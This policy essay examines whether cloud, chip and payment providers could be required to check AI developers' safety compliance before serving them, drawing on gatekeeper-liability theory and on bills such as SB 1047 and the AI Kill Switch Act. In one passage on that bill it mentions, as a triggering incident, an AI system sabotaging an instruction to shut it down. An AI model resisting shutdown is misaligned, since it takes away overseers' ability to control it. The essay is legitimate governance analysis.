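# Cloud, chip and payment providers as gatekeepers of AI developers' safety compliance

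## Who the intermediaries are and what they would be asked to do

AI developers depend on other companies for chips, data-centre space, rented computing, card processing, loans and insurance. Some AI governance proposals would use this dependence to enforce safety rules by forbidding suppliers to serve a developer that cannot show it complies, much as anti-money-laundering law makes banks check their customers. The suppliers would then be gatekeepers, private companies that can prevent another company's misconduct by refusing to serve it, and that the law may require to do so. The proposals concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, which also use the most compute (the processing power needed to train and run a model).

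Suppose such a developer asks a cloud company to rent it 20,000 AI chips for nine months. Under the proposal, the cloud company would have to see proof of compliance, such as a licence, a registration, a published safety framework or an independent auditor's report, before switching the chips on. A provider that switched them on without this proof would itself break the law. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic version, in which regulators could make providers withhold compute for any training run above a certain size until the developer proves that it has taken the required steps, such as notifying the government or obtaining an approval. The provider would check the document without judging whether the model is safe, so the check can be no more reliable than the process that produced the document.

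### Measuring a training run

A rule about runs "above a certain size" needs a unit. The usual one is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The total FLOP that a developer spends on training measures the model's compute, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. A compute threshold is a total above which a rule begins to apply. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, set one at 10²⁶ FLOP for reporting, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to trigger safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), as Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

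A provider can estimate a customer's total computation from billing records by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed the customer is likely to achieve, and the rental time. Heim and colleagues estimate that about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed, perform 10²⁶ operations. At the same rate, the 20,000 chips in the example would need about 270 days to reach the American figure and 27 days to reach the European one. Faster chips would shorten both times. The estimate is an upper limit on the computation used to train any single model, since the customer may spend part of the rental on small experiments or on answering users' queries.

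The compute used to train a model is a rough measure of how dangerous it is. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that AlphaFold 2, which outperformed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained with fewer than 10²³ operations, and that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. A compute threshold therefore suits risks from the very largest models, and even for those it needs regular revision.

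### Two chains of suppliers

The compute supply chain starts with a chip designer such as Nvidia. A foundry manufactures the chips, a server maker builds them into machines, and a data-centre operator supplies the building, power and cooling. A cloud company then rents out the computing power. Any company that rents out compute is a compute provider, whether it is a cloud giant or a specialist data-centre operator. One firm can play several of these roles. Google, for example, builds data centres for its own models. A developer that uses its own chips and data centres (self-supply) has no outside provider that could refuse it service. Heim and colleagues wanted their rules to cover in-house provision too, though they conceded that a provider and a developer inside one firm have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports.

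Some stages of the chain are chokepoints, where so few companies operate that a refusal is hard to get round. According to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, a few firms, often just one, dominate chip design, chip fabrication and fabrication equipment manufacturing. Cloud provision is also concentrated, but less so. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give three physical reasons why compute suits this kind of control better than data or algorithms do: large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold chips from particular buyers, and chips and their use are easy to count.

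The tightest chokepoints are far from the conduct that a safety rule regulates. A foundry makes chips for a designer and has little idea who will train what on them. Discussing export controls in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) wrote that nobody can recall an exported chip or control what its owner does with it, whereas a cloud provider can see how much compute each customer uses and can cut off access at any stage.

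The money chain carries revenue to the developer. When someone subscribes to a chatbot by card, the payment goes through a card network and a processor to the acquiring bank, which lets the developer accept cards and is responsible to the network for the developer. Lenders and insurers also provide financial services to developers, but they are outside this chain. Lenders have become more important because developers now finance computing capacity with debt. In June 2026 a group including the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and the chip company Broadcom was seeking about $35 billion to supply Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with more than a gigawatt of capacity, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). A company set up for the purpose buys the chips and leases the capacity to Anthropic, and the lenders count on the long-term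 lease payments.

| Link | What it could withhold | When the developer would probably feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | New chips, technical support | At the next order; chips already delivered keep working |
| Foundry | Manufacture of the designer's chips | After months, along with every other customer of that designer |
| Server maker | New machines, spare parts | After weeks or months |
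| Data-centre operator | Power, cooling, physical access | Within hours or days |
| Cloud company | Access to rented chips | Almost at once |
| Card network, processor, acquiring bank | Card payments | Within days for income, later for research |
| Lender | New loans, instalments not yet paid out | At the next financing |
| Insurer | Cover | Usually at renewal |

The timings are estimates based on how each business works, and contracts could lengthen any of them. They suggest that the two chains suit different jobs. Only the data-centre operator and the cloud company can stop a training run already under way, and even then a developer that has saved its progress can resume elsewhere if it finds the chips. A bank's refusal cuts off the developer's subscription income without stopping the run. This hurts a young company that depends on card payments far more than one with large reserves or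 with business customers who pay by bank transfer. A lender has the most power before it signs, because stopping the chips over a safety breach afterwards would also endanger the lease payments that are supposed to repay the loan.

Cutting off a developer quickly can also harm its customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that the cloud companies that rent out chips for training also serve inference, the running of finished models for users. If a provider closes a developer's whole account, hospitals and businesses that had built on the developer's model may lose it the same day. Heim and colleagues therefore also listed milder steps, including slowing access, reducing the amount of compute and stopping only the workload that raised concern.

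### From keeping records to refusing service

Proposals for gatekeepers vary widely in what they would require. The lightest duty is to keep records. In the example, the cloud company would record who rented the 20,000 chips, who owns that customer, and how much compute it used. Providers already hold much of this information for billing. Regulators could consult the records after an accident, or with a warrant.

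A duty to report goes further, because the provider must inform the government without being asked. It might have to notify an agency if the customer looks likely to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP of rented computing. Executive Order 14110 directed the US Commerce Department to require such reports about foreign customers training very large models, and the department proposed rules to do so. The provider could keep serving the customer after reporting.

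Verifying means testing what the customer claims. The provider would compare the customer's name with official registries, ask the issuing body whether a licence is real, and check whether the pattern of use fits the stated purpose. Some claims are much easier to test than others. In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably recognise a large training run from technical data they already had, but would need to see a developer's code and data to confirm that it had run a particular safety test.

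Refusal is the strictest duty, and the one that makes a supplier a gatekeeper in the full sense. Its errors also do the most harm. A mistake in a provider's records about a customer does the customer little harm, but wrongly leaving 20,000 chips switched off can wreck a lawful business. Refusal usually follows from verification, but Heim and colleagues insisted on treating the two separately. A provider may have to cut off a customer because of information from the police that it could never have found itself, and a violation that it does find may call for only a report or a fine.

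### Where the idea was set out

The first model was banking's know-your-customer (KYC) check, a duty to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for. Banks must identify the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls the customer, directly or through other companies. Egan and Heim worked out how to apply KYC checks to cloud computing, and credited Microsoft with proposing the idea earlier. OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, were advocating something similar in 2023, according to Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*.

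Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would identify any customer approaching a compute threshold, along with its directors and owners. The provider would also record the purpose of the rental, watch for changes in use, and report customers that matched a government list of high-risk features. Much of Egan and Heim's concern was with Chinese firms renting chips they could not lawfully import, but they also raised the possibility of checking safety compliance. If the government made the leading companies' voluntary safety commitments compulsory, providers could use the same check to confirm that a customer met them before giving it access.

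The analogy may not support that extension. A bank can check an identity against passports, company registries and sanctions lists. No equivalent list exists for safe development until some authority decides what counts as safe and certifies who has achieved it. The check may also reveal a developer's commercial secrets to a company with a stake in one of its rivals. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, would have to report on start-ups that rented its computers to build a competitor to ChatGPT.

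Heim and colleagues widened the scheme in 2024 by giving compute providers four roles. Providers would act as securers, protecting models and data from theft; as record keepers, holding information about customers and their use of compute; as verifiers, checking identities and activities; and as enforcers, restricting customers that broke the rules. Heim and colleagues treated reporting to government as a separate obligation. They rated closing a customer's account as highly feasible because providers already do it. At the time, providers could not block a particular model unless they could see the customer's code or data.

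Their paper sets out the fullest version of the idea, but it does not describe current practice. They called it a conceptual model and said it was not "a comprehensive policy blueprint". Its American case study rests on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in effect. Even while the order stood, the government could make providers cut off only foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. The missing pieces they named include formal rules for when a developer may have compute on a given scale, a division of authority between government and industry, and a process for appeals. Their evidence shows that a provider can cut off a customer, but not whether the threat of being cut off would make developers safer, which nobody had tried.

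A later proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would also require providers to confirm that customers comply with safety regulations, and to deny above-threshold compute to anyone unverified. *Beyond Training*, however, cites an argument by Alexander that capable open-weight models make control at the cloud partly obsolete, because anyone can download them and run them without going through a few large providers.

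### Gatekeeper duties, direct regulation and private choice

Most AI safety legislation regulates the developer itself. For example, the Secure AI Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. Release would not need the government's approval. King & Spalding judged the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). If a developer ignored such a law, the government would pursue the developer, but the developer's cloud company could lawfully keep serving it.

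A gatekeeper duty would put the cloud company at legal risk too. It cannot replace direct regulation, because the developer must first have some rule to comply with. Heim and colleagues presented their scheme as a complement to such rules.

Suppliers can also set conditions that no law requires. A cloud company could write safety requirements into its terms of service and drop customers that broke them. Nvidia has set a comparable condition over China, requiring partners to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. It has also told smaller cloud providers to use its software for tracking where their chips are, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. It is hard to tell how voluntary such conditions are when the government is tightening its own rules at the same time.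 But a supplier can drop any condition it set voluntarily, and its rivals don't have to adopt it.

As of December 2026, no known law makes a chip sale, a cloud contract or a payment service conditional on proof of AI safety. The accord on internal controls and audits that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and the executive order he signed the same day puts no obligations on private parties, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips does restrict whom data centres may serve, but the restriction depends on where the customer has its headquarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

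The closest existing duty is the one China places on app stores. Since 15 July 2026, before listing an AI companion app, one that simulates a personality for continuing emotional interaction, they have had to verify that it has completed the applicable safety assessment and filings. If they find a violation, they must take action, such as refusing to list the app or removing it, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The app stores play the same role as the cloud company in the example of the 20,000 chips, except that they control a developer's access to the public and cannot restrict training.

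## Theory: when a third party can enforce a rule

Legal scholars have studied duties like the one on Chinese app stores since the 1980s. The usual starting point is Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), which examines when the law should penalise people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might have been able to prevent the wrong. Kraakman's examples range from accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud to proposals for punishing employers who hire illegal immigrants. In most such cases the law also pursues the wrongdoer, and relies on the wrongdoer's business contacts for additional enforcement. Kraakman used the term gatekeeper liability for cases in which the contact can disrupt the misconduct by withholding cooperation.

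He set four conditions for imposing it, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. In plainer words, they are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
2. Private companies have little or no reason of their own to police it.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whoever else the wrongdoer could deal with.
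4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people, since a gatekeeper with policing duties becomes harder for everyone to deal with. He was writing about lawyers, accountants and white-collar crime. Zittrain and others later applied the framework to internet companies. Applying it to chip and cloud providers extends it further, and how well it fits depends on facts that neither writer had reason to consider.

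### Bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers by how closely they deal with the people they watch. A bouncer turns away anyone who fails a simple test. A chaperone has a long relationship with a client, follows what the client does and can influence it. A whistleblower only alerts the authorities. In the 20,000-chip example, a cloud company that checks a licence and then switches the chips on is a bouncer. If it followed the customer's work for nine months and asked about anything odd, it would be a chaperone.

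Chaperoning requires knowledge of both the client's business and the rules. Lawyers and accountants already have this knowledge, as Zittrain points out, whereas the operators of early online bulletin boards would have had to acquire it and then judge whether their users' posts were true. A cloud company falls in between, because it can closely monitor how a customer uses its machines, but judging whether a model is dangerous isn't part of its business unless it also trains models, as Google does. Proposals that rely on a certificate would therefore use providers as bouncers.

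The law can also make monitoring itself risky. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases from the 1990s. CompuServe, an online service, escaped liability for a newsletter in its library because the court wrongly believed that it could not screen what users uploaded. Prodigy did screen messages, so a court held it to the stricter standard of a publisher over a post about an investment bank. That court accepted that Prodigy might respond by screening less. Congress replaced the Prodigy rule by statute in 1996, but the same mistake would be easy to make with compute. If a provider is liable only for violations it noticed, its safest policy is not to monitor. A fixed duty to keep certain records removes that option.

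### When a provider refuses a customer

A bouncer that works for profit will weigh the risk of a penalty against the income from the customer. Let p be the chance that a regulator penalises the provider over a particular customer, F the penalty, and m the provider's profit from that customer. The provider refuses when

p × F > m

Suppose, as an invented example, that the fine, F, is $10 million. The provider refuses a customer worth $50,000 in profit once the probability of a fine, p, exceeds 0.5%, because 0.5% of $10 million is $50,000. It never refuses a customer worth $500 million, because even if the fine were certain, it would take only a fiftieth of the profit. The small customer might be a university laboratory and the large one a frontier developer. A fixed fine can therefore lead the provider to refuse customers the rule was not meant to catch while it keeps serving the one the rule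 was written for. Over-refusal means dropping lawful customers because checking them costs more than they earn the provider. Banks call this de-risking, and researchers have observed it in finance.

The expected fine only has to exceed the profit the provider would lose by refusing, which may be much less than the customer's whole contract. Suppose chips are scarce and another customer would bring in $495 million for the same machines. Refusing the $500 million customer then costs only $5 million, and the $10 million fine is enough once p exceeds 50%. A provider therefore loses less by being strict when demand is high, and more when it has built a data centre for one developer or owns shares in that developer.

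*Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (2002), by Assaf Hamdani, attributes over-refusal to losses that fall on users rather than on the intermediary. Its example is Yale University, which blocked its students' access to the file-sharing service Napster immediately after the rock group Metallica sued the university in 2000. Yale faced the legal risk, but its students lost the most from the block. Under strict liability, which penalises a company however careful it was, an intermediary in Yale's position will block too much. Hamdani argued that the remedy should depend on how much the intermediary itself loses by refusing. He thought that strict liability with reduced penalties could work for auction sites, whose fees rise with each sale, but not for a university that gives access away. Cloud companies charge for use, so in this respect they are closer to auction sites than to Yale.

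Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, thought Hamdani had misstated the problem, because every seller in a competitive market earns little from its marginal customer, and a provider that wants a larger share of the customer's gains can raise its price. They saw the real difficulty as customers who create benefits for other people, which no price will capture. They would keep the liability and subsidise those customers, much as a city enforces its health code on restaurants even though restaurants bring trade to their neighbours. For compute, this reply is convincing about a start-up with investors, which can pay extra to cover a provider's risk. It is less convincing about a university laboratory working on, say, vaccines, unless someone pays the subsidy.

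Raising prices has a further drawback, which Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) describes. If a gatekeeper cannot tell its clients apart, it charges all of them for the risk, and the higher price may drive out only the law-abiding ones. Suppose a provider has 100 customers and expects a $10 million fine over one of them, but does not know which. It must add $100,000 to each bill. A laboratory that would have paid only $80,000 more leaves, while a developer that expects to make millions by skipping safety tests stays. Once half the customers have left, the surcharge doubles to $200,000. Hamdani weighed this drawback against the prospect that liability would also make gatekeepers monitor their clients and stop some misconduct. Which effect is larger depends on whether gatekeepers can use monitoring to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

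Besides serving or refusing a customer, the provider could pay to find out whether the customer is breaking the rule. The Laboratorium (2023) described a similar economic model of content moderation, in which a platform that knows only the probability that an item is harmful can take it down, leave it up, or pay to learn the truth. If there is a 1% chance that the $50,000 customer is breaking the rule, and the regulator catches every violation, serving that customer unchecked means an expected fine of $100,000, so the provider would refuse. If a conclusive check costs $30,000, the provider will pay for it, because it has a 99% chance of keeping the customer and expects to come out $19,500 ahead. If the check costs $60,000, the provider will refuse the customer without checking. It would not pay for any check on the $500 million customer, because it would keep serving that customer whatever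 it found.

### Fines, safe harbours and what they change

Lawmakers can scale the fine to the provider's size or to the customer's. The comparison below assumes a provider with $100 billion in total revenue and a 25% profit margin on each customer.

| Penalty | Refuses the $50,000 customer when p exceeds | Refuses the $500 million customer when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine of $10 million | 0.5% | Never |
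| 5% of the provider's total revenue | 0.001% | 10% |
| Ten times the revenue from that customer | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A fine based on the provider's total revenue gives it a reason to refuse even its largest customer, but makes small customers almost impossible to keep. A fine based on what the customer pays the provider treats large and small customers alike. John Coffee, a scholar of corporate law, made a related proposal to cap the liability of fraudulent companies' auditors and underwriters at a multiple of their revenue from the client. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, replied with a scheme in which gatekeepers would behave more like insurers. All of these penalties deter less when the provider cannot pay them in full. Ten times the revenue from the large customer is $20 billion, but a specialist data-centre operator worth $2 billion would be deterred no more by that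 fine than by one of $2 billion.

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has taken specified precautions. In this case, a provider would face no penalty over a developer whose certificate it had checked. For certified customers p falls to about zero, so the provider has no reason to refuse the laboratory as long as checking costs less than $50,000. This is close to one of Hamdani's remedies, in which the state decides how much monitoring is enough, instead of the intermediary.

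For customers without a certificate, p becomes the chance that the regulator notices. If that chance is 60%, a fixed fine of $10 million has an expected cost of $6 million, so the provider still keeps the $500 million customer. The fine would have to exceed about $833 million for refusal to be more profitable. A safe harbour therefore addresses the refusal of lawful customers, but it does nothing to make providers refuse large unlawful ones. That requires a high penalty. The two work well together, because a high penalty deters providers from serving lawful customers much less when they know exactly how to avoid it.

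A provider with a valid certificate on file has no reason to look further, even if the auditor was lax. American copyright law offers a partial answer to this weakness. Lichtman and Posner describe how the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 limits a service provider's liability if, among other things, it did not know of the infringement, was not aware of facts that made it apparent, and acted quickly to disable access. A compute law could likewise withdraw protection from a provider that knew a certificate was false. But that would reward providers for not looking, as the Prodigy ruling did, unless the law also specified what they had to check.

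### What a state gains from controlling a hub

Kraakman's conditions concern a gatekeeper and its clients. In *Weaponized interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman study the networks around such companies and the states that govern them. They observe that many networks grow lopsided, with a few nodes far more connected than the rest. A state with authority over those hubs can gather information from them. It can also deny adversaries access to the network, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". A government with authority over a cloud company would have both powers, through the company's usage records and its control over customers' accounts.

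Farrell and Newman add that, to use a hub this way, a state needs effective jurisdiction over it and suitable domestic institutions and norms. The United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia and the largest American cloud companies, but under its present law no authority certifies safe development, so it lacks the institution a safety rule would need. Farrell and Newman tested their argument on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for payments, and on the internet, and both cases matched their expectations. Two case studies can make a mechanism plausible, but they cannot show how often it succeeds. Both also concern states acting against adversaries, whereas a safety rule would mostly govern a state's own companies.

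Refusing service can undermine reporting, because a developer whose account a provider closes may move to a supplier whose records the government cannot see. This is an argument for having gatekeepers report developers rather than refuse them service. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) describes a reporting duty that Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. Gatekeepers would have to tell regulators about suspected wrongdoing but would not have to disrupt it, and existing liability would remain. For a training run that might do serious harm within weeks, a report helps only if the government can act on it in time.

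### Whether direct penalties are enough

In the internet cases, governments turned to intermediaries because intermediaries could find wrongdoers whom governments could not. MacCarthy (2010) reports this rationale from the debate over payment companies and online liability. It mostly does not apply to frontier AI, whose developers are few, large and easy to find, with offices, assets and executives that a court can reach. A government can order them to run safety tests and fine them if they refuse. On this view, Kraakman's requirement that direct penalties fail is not met, and a gatekeeper duty adds cost and over-refusal without any benefit.

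Weak penalties in existing bills do not rebut this objection. The minimum fine in Senator Warner's Secure AI Act is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. A developer with billions in revenue could treat that as a running cost, but the obvious remedy is a larger fine. Kraakman's test is whether any practicable penalty would work, however low the present one is.

A better reply comes from Lichtman and Posner's account of when direct liability fails. Their example was people who write computer viruses, who are almost impossible to trace and usually cannot pay for the damage when caught. Some AI developers could be similarly out of reach. One might rent chips through shell companies, so that no regulator knows it exists. Another might be based abroad, with no assets that a domestic court can seize, but still depend on domestic suppliers. A third might be well known and defy the law, perhaps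 because it expects to be far ahead of its rivals before any case ends. Even a rich and law-abiding developer cannot pay for a large enough disaster, so the threat of damages deters it less than it should. Fines for skipping precautions, imposed before any harm occurs, avoid that last problem.

Different cases call for different duties. Once a government has identified a defiant or foreign developer, it can list that developer and forbid suppliers to serve it, as it does with sanctions. Providers then only have to check customers against the list and watch for shell companies. A standing duty to demand proof of compliance from every large customer is justified mainly where the government does not yet know whom to look for. It could also save time against a known developer, since the provider would withhold the chips without waiting for an official to act.

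The objection is therefore strongest when the developer is well known and within reach of the courts, as the leading American companies are in the United States. The reply is strongest when developers hide, operate abroad or defy the law. But those developers also have the most reason to find other suppliers, so Kraakman's third condition is hardest to meet in the cases where his first is easiest.

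### Cloud, chip and payment firms compared

Cloud, chip and payment providers have no strong reason of their own to police AI safety. They profit from a developer's growth, and if its model harms strangers, they lose little unless a court holds them responsible or the scandal drives away their customers. An acquiring bank does have reason to watch for fraud, but customers' card payments for a badly tested model can still be valid. Suppliers would have a stronger reason to police safety if courts began to hold them liable for what developers did with their services, or if their own insurers demanded checks.

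The three kinds of firm differ most in their ability to prevent violations. A cloud company is the best placed when the developer rents its machines, because it can stop a training run on them. Whether that is enough depends on how many developers own their chips, how quickly a developer can switch providers, and whether providers abroad have the same duty. Zittrain writes that the music industry's victory over Grokster, a file-sharing company, had no practical effect on the use of such software, partly because newer systems had no central service that a court could shut down. Similarly, a developer that trained on its own chips would have no cloud provider able to stop the run.

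A chip designer's refusal to sell is harder to get round but affects only future orders, so how well it works depends on how long the chips already in use remain good enough and how easily a developer can buy through resellers. Zittrain expected regulators who could no longer control the network to turn to software authors and ask them to write programs that they could recall or modify after users had obtained them. A chip that its designer could disable remotely would be the hardware equivalent, and would give the designer, even after a sale, some of the power a cloud company has.

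Payment firms cannot stop a training run. In a message that McCullagh (2005) circulated as *How to regulate the Net?*, Seth Belzley argued that gatekeeper liability for intermediaries such as payment companies was likely to be the most effective way to end certain illegal online conduct. That is plausible for a site that exists to sell something unlawful, since it has no reason to operate if it cannot collect money. An AI developer can train a model before earning money from it, so how much pressure a payment firm can exert depends on the developer's card income and reserves.

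Most developers will deal with several gatekeepers. Earlier theory tended to treat each gatekeeper as acting independently, and *Multiple Gatekeepers* extends it to cases where one gatekeeper's power to deter fraud depends on the others. For AI developers' suppliers, it matters whether they are substitutes or successive links in a chain. If ten cloud companies each independently refuse an uncertified developer 95% of the time, the chance that all ten refuse is about 60%, and the developer needs only one to accept. If the developer also needs a chip seller and a data-centre operator, and each of the three stages as a whole refuses 60% of the time, again independently, the chance that at least one stage stops it is about 94%. These percentages are invented, and refusals will not be independent if suppliers share information or if each assumes that another has done the checking. Still, the example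 suggests placing duties at several stages of the chain, and at stages with very few firms.

The cost of detection depends on what the gatekeeper must detect. A cloud company can tell from its billing records which customers might be above a threshold. A chip designer knows its direct buyers but may lose track of the chips after a resale. An acquiring bank sees a merchant's name and turnover, neither of which reveals the size of a training run, so it would need a public list of the developers that the rule covers. None of the three can cheaply judge whether a developer has tested its model properly. If a trustworthy body has already judged this and keeps a register, all three can look up the answer at little cost. Without such a register, payment firms and chip designers do not meet Kraakman's last condition, and a cloud company could meet it only by becoming a chaperone.

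## Laws and bills: what intermediaries must check, and what would count as proof of safety

Two American proposals from 2024, a draft rule from the US Commerce Department and a clause in California's bill SB 1047, would have given cloud companies duties over AI training, but neither would have made them check whether a developer was following safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and no final version of the rule is known. Most newer laws and bills regulate developers directly, but several produce, or would produce, a document that a gatekeeper could check.

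### The federal proposal on cloud customers

The Commerce Department published its draft on 29 January 2024 to carry out two presidential orders (Arnold & Porter, 2024). Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, called for cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order, extended this to foreign resellers of American cloud services and added reports on foreign customers who train large models. The 2021 order was a response to hackers who rent American servers, so the draft covered nearly all rented computing, including free trials, whether or not the customer worked on AI.

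The full text appears in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Before opening an account, a provider would have had to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner was an individual who had substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25% of it. If they were all US persons, none of the other duties would have applied, so an American frontier developer with American owners would only have had to prove that status. Otherwise the provider would have had to collect names, addresses, contact details, internet addresses and the source of payment, verify the identities, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

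None of the draft's duties to refuse service depended on a developer's safety record. Each provider had to write down when it would decline or close an account because it could not verify the customer's identity. It also had to drop a foreign reseller within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed faults in its own checks. Commerce could also order providers to ban or restrict accounts, either for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious cyber activity or for customers in a country where such activity was common. Providers would have had 180 days to comply with such an order, twice the length of the 90-day training run in Heim and colleagues' estimate. That is too slow to stop a dangerous training run, though it might suit a campaign against a persistent hacking group.

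For AI training itself, the draft required a provider to notify Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber use. The draft set no compute threshold, leaving the technical criteria to later guidance. In one of its examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits, which the developer intends to use to train such a model. In another, a training run that was too small to report at first becomes reportable after the developer changes its training procedure. The provider had to report the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, the developer's measures for protecting the finished model from theft, and any related security breaches in the previous four years. It did not have to report anything about safety tests, including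 whether the developer had run any.

The maximum civil fine per violation was the greater of $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) and twice the value of the transaction. This is close to the fine based on a customer's payments in the earlier comparison. At the same 25% profit margin, a provider facing a fine of twice the transaction would refuse a customer of any size once the probability of the fine exceeded 12.5%. For customers paying less than $125,000, the $250,000 fine applies, so the provider would refuse at a lower probability. The draft also offered a kind of safe harbour, under which providers with an approved programme for deterring abuse could be exempted from the identity checks but not from the duty to report training runs.

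In March 2025, more than a year after the rule's publication, AGORA still listed it as proposed. By then President Trump had revoked the Biden order on which the training reports and reseller duties were based. The identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, so a later administration could revive them without a new AI order. McClafferty and Mince (2024) point out in *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* that Commerce did not read the draft as covering American providers' foreign subsidiaries, a gap that a revived version would need to close. The government has since restricted some rentals to foreign customers through export controls.

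### The computing-cluster clause in SB 1047

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied to American customers as well. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is on the order of 100,000 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips. A cluster of this size could perform 10²⁶ operations in one to two months. If the 20,000 chips in the running example were H100s and made up the provider's entire cluster, the clause would not have covered the provider, even though the chips could also perform 10²⁶ operations in nine months.

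The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model". At first, this meant a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing at market prices. The operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. For repeat customers, it had to repeat these steps before each use. It had to keep its records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request, but did not have to report anyone unasked. California Assembly staff called these duties "know your customer" requirements.

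The bill would also have required California's cloud companies to be able to promptly shut down any machines that a customer was using to train or run models. But it did not specify when they had to do so, and it did not require them to refuse service to anyone.

The same bill required developers to produce the kind of documents a gatekeeper would need. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year and send the Attorney General a compliance statement signed by a senior officer. The cluster clause did not require operators to check any of these documents. Adding that requirement could have made operators gatekeepers, but it would have achieved little for a new developer's first training run. The compliance statement was not due until 30 days after the developer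 first released the model or used it beyond training and testing, and the first audit might also have come too late. When an operator was deciding whether to provide the chips, the only document certain to exist was the developer's own protocol.

Operators faced small fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used, so the maximum for a covered model was more than $10 million. Fines of $50,000 may be enough to make a cloud company keep records that it mostly has already, but they would not make it turn away a frontier developer.

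### Rules for developers, and whether they reach the cloud

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act places these duties on the model's "provider", meaning the company that puts it on the market. A company that only rents chips to the developer has no duty under these rules to check the developer's compliance or refuse it service.

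In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at market prices, and to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from answering queries, cut off users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents, such as when a system sabotages an instruction to shut down. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million for other violations. $20 million is about two weeks' revenue from the system for a company that only just meets the revenue test, and about three and a half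 hours' revenue for a developer earning $50 billion a year.

The company itself would carry out the shutdown, as Anadolu explains, and the department would have no direct access to its servers. The bill would not cover a cloud company that only rents out chips, because that company does not offer its customer's model to anyone. But the definition depends on operating a system, which a company can do without having developed it, so a cloud company that hosts another developer's model and sells access to it could be covered if it earned enough from the model. A commentator interviewed by TechTarget similarly thought that the bill was aimed at the companies that make the technology available, and that few would meet the revenue test. A covered cloud company would have to be able to switch the model off for its own users, but it would not have to check the developer's safety record beforehand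 or withhold chips for training.

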